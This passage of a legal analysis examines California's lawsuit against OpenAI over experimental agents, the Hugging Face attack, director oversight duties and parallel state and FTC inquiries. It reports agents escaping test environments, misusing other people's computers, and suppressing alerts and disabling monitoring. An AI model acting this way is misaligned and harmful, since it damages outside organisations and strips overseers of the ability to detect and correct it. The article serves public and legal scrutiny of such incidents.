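According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The larger figure is among the strongest parts of the state's case because it comes from OpenAI. But it is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted as a loss of control, since an agent that opens a forbidden web page and one that attacks another company might each count once.

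The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. Bonta served a subpoena on September 30 (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued 47 days later. He alleges that by then OpenAI had handed over only some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and had refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

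### OpenAI's response

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack, OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri promised to keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

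OpenAI had announced some of these changes in August, including more isolated test environments. It also said it would slow model development while overhauling its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

Federal investigators are also examining incidents at Anthropic, which supports Pusateri's point about other labs, but a practice does not become lawful because competitors share it. The argument could even hurt OpenAI, since OpenAI should have expected a danger that every lab has identified. The rest of the statement concerns the months after the attack and does not address the allegation that OpenAI overlooked signs of escape in the weeks before it.

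### What the state has to prove

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A public nuisance interferes with rights that a community or a large number of people share. Bonta can win on either ground by proving what OpenAI did and what it told the public, without proving what any director knew or intended.

The claim about misleading statements looks more straightforward because the state can compare OpenAI's public assurances with its testing practices. The nuisance claim may be harder to establish because the known victims are particular organizations, such as Hugging Face, and most internet users have so far suffered no harm from OpenAI's agents. Bonta argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from a company's unsafe experiments. A judge would have to accept that the risk of future attacks already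 interferes with the public's rights.

Nuisance offers the state a useful remedy in return. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to abate the nuisance, meaning to remove the danger, and to stop the practices the state considers unlawful. The complaint also seeks:

- civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law;
- the return of money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly;
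- any profits that OpenAI made from the violations.

The penalties could be trivial or enormous, depending on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control counted once, each of the two defendants would owe $200,000. If the court instead counted each person OpenAI misled, and there were a million of them, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. Profits may be hard to calculate because OpenAI was not selling the experimental models. The state would probably have to show that the alleged shortcuts brought products to market sooner, or that customers paid because they believed the safety claims.

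Penalties would also reduce the OpenAI Foundation's charitable assets, a difficulty that a court order to improve testing would mostly avoid.

### The allegations and the oversight duty

A stockholder suing OpenAI Group's directors for failed oversight would have to show that they made no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or that they knowingly ignored warning signs. Some of Bonta's allegations bear on each of these. But the complaint uses "OpenAI" for the Foundation, OpenAI Group and the unnamed defendants together, so an allegation that "OpenAI" knew something could mean that an engineer, a manager or a director knew it.

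| Allegation | Part of the oversight duty | What a case against directors would still need |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later | Reporting system | Proof that the board had made no attempt to hear about escapes |
| OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs of escape | Warning signs | Proof that the signs reached directors |
| OpenAI kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate | Warning signs | Proof that directors knew this and let the tests continue |
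| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | Either | The date of each incident, and which ones directors heard about |
| OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards | Either, as a possible broken law | Proof that directors knew the statements were false, or had set up no way to find out |

The late discovery of the attack probably would not be enough to hold directors liable, because OpenAI, unlike Blue Bell, already had a safety committee. A stockholder would have to show that the Safety and Security Committee oversaw only releases and that no director had arranged to be told about experiments.

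The alleged warning signs matter more because they closely resemble what later went wrong, which the Boeing ruling requires of a red flag. Agents had allegedly already escaped and were misusing other people's computers. If directors read about these escapes and knowingly did nothing, a stockholder would have a much stronger case than Boeing's stockholders did.

Bonta's wording leaves open whether OpenAI was careless or deliberately neglectful. He alleges in the complaint that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs. In a November 22 newsletter, quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), he wrote that the company "disregarded red flags". The difference hardly affects California's case, since careless monitoring and deliberate neglect could both endanger the public, but it could decide a suit against directors.

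Testing models without their usual protections is different, because somebody must have decided to do it. There can be good reasons for it, since testers may not discover what a model can do if its safeguards make it refuse. If OpenAI Group's board approved the practice after studying the danger to outsiders, the PBC safe harbor would probably protect the directors, although the company's charter forbids them to count profit as a reason. If managers made the decision alone, a stockholder would have to ask whether the board had any means of learning about it.

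Once OpenAI announced the attack on July 21, its directors could hardly claim not to know that agents might escape. The dates of the other incidents therefore matter. The complaint refers to similar attacks that OpenAI and others have "identified" since July, but those attacks could have happened before then. If an escape happened in September, a court would want to know what the directors had done in August. The slowdown and the new test environments would help the directors, because the Boeing ruling protects directors whose remedies are honest but ineffective.

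A victory for California would make a stockholder's suit against the directors easier. A finding that OpenAI broke the law would help the stockholder show a legal violation, which such suits usually require, and the penalties would be a loss that the stockholder could ask the directors to repay. The stockholder would still have to prove that the directors acted in bad faith.

### What the boards were told

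Nobody outside OpenAI can yet judge its directors' oversight, because the public evidence does not show what they knew. Investigators would need to establish:

- whether anyone told OpenAI Group's board about escaped agents before the attack;
- whether the Safety and Security Committee received the same information, and when;
- who approved the tests, and what they had read about the danger to outsiders;
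- how many of the 80 or more losses of control each board knew about while the public knew of 27;
- what each board ordered after July, and whether it checked the results.

California could answer few of these questions from the material that OpenAI has allegedly provided, because messages to outsiders are unlikely to include board minutes or managers' reports to directors.

The information may also have been lost before it reached a board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, reports that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team shortly before the attack. If so, the directors may have lost one of the groups best placed to warn them. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) notes that testing organizations such as the nonprofit METR have told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under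 test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

Boone reports that in early October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta cites both disclosures against OpenAI. A board that has read them can't safely assume there were no escapes just because there were no alerts, so it would need some other check, such as a regular outside review of the records.

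### Why the case does not rest on charity law

The complaint's caption does not allege a breach of charitable duty or of the 2025 commitments, and it names no director. The opening paragraphs, which summarize the case, do not raise these subjects either. Critics involved in the *OpenAI Report Card* had warned Bonta in a May 2026 letter that the boards' structure lacked "sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight".

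The reasons for leaving out charity law can only be inferred, but the most likely one is a lack of evidence. To show that the Foundation's directors failed in their duties, Bonta would need the internal records that OpenAI has allegedly withheld. The consumer and nuisance claims can start from the attack itself, OpenAI's public statements and its admission about the 80 incidents. Suing also lets the state ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce documents.

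The 2025 commitments are also a poor match for the facts of the case, since they don't cover incident reports or the security of test environments. Most of the safety promises concern who has authority over safety. Bonta could not easily prove that OpenAI had broken them without knowing what the Safety and Security Committee was told and whether anyone overruled it.

The available remedies may have influenced the choice too. A judge can order a company to fix a test environment, whereas replacing a charity's directors would take a long time and would not by itself secure one. Bonta may also not have wanted to attack a structure that he had praised in October 2025 for making safety a priority. There is no direct evidence of that motive, and the practical reasons are enough to explain the choice.

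The legal grounds California chose do not explain why its complaint names no individuals. The Florida Attorney General, who sued in June 2026, also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, but seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable for his conduct as founder and chief executive. California could still replace its unnamed defendants with named people, or ask the court for permission to add charity claims.

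As the case stands, California could win without a court deciding whether OpenAI's directors fulfilled their duties. But the Foundation is a defendant, so an order could bind the charity as well as the business. A settlement could go beyond the two legal grounds and require, for example, that OpenAI report every loss of control to the Safety and Security Committee.

### Delaware and the other states

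On November 2, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that the state's justice department had served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI. The subpoena does not accuse anyone of breaking the law, but it could matter more to the directors than California's lawsuit does, because Delaware law sets their duties.

Alabama may also obtain evidence about the boards. In its August subpoena, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) defined "OpenAI" to include the OpenAI Foundation and board members, so the subpoena could cover directors' own records of the attack. Alabama issued it under a consumer protection law, which gives the state no role in supervising a Delaware charity, but Alabama's findings could help an attorney general who has that role.

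At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI when California filed its case, according to Boone. Those lawsuits concern harm ChatGPT allegedly does to users, especially children, and have little to do with experimental agents.

### The federal inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer protection law, sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14, 2026. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026), citing an unnamed source, reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long. The FTC wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. It also plans to make senior executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organizations. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it would "engage constructively with the FTC".

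The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC, like Bonta, is comparing what the companies promised with what they did. Its inquiry could produce useful evidence about directors, particularly if executives testify about what they told their boards. But the FTC cannot use consumer protection law to enforce a PBC's balancing requirement or a charity's purpose.

In early October, the federal government also addressed a gap in the 2025 commitments when a White House task force that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson helps lead announced that all AI companies must report incidents immediately and fix them. Curi describes this as a mandate but does not identify a penalty for ignoring it. The reports would go to the government, and a company's directors might still not see them.

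### The case in December 2026

On December 5, 2026, California's lawsuit was less than three weeks old. Defendants in California civil cases normally have 30 days after receiving the complaint to respond, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before December 16. OpenAI's public statements do not show which allegations it will deny. It may first ask the judge to dismiss part of the case, most obviously the nuisance claim.
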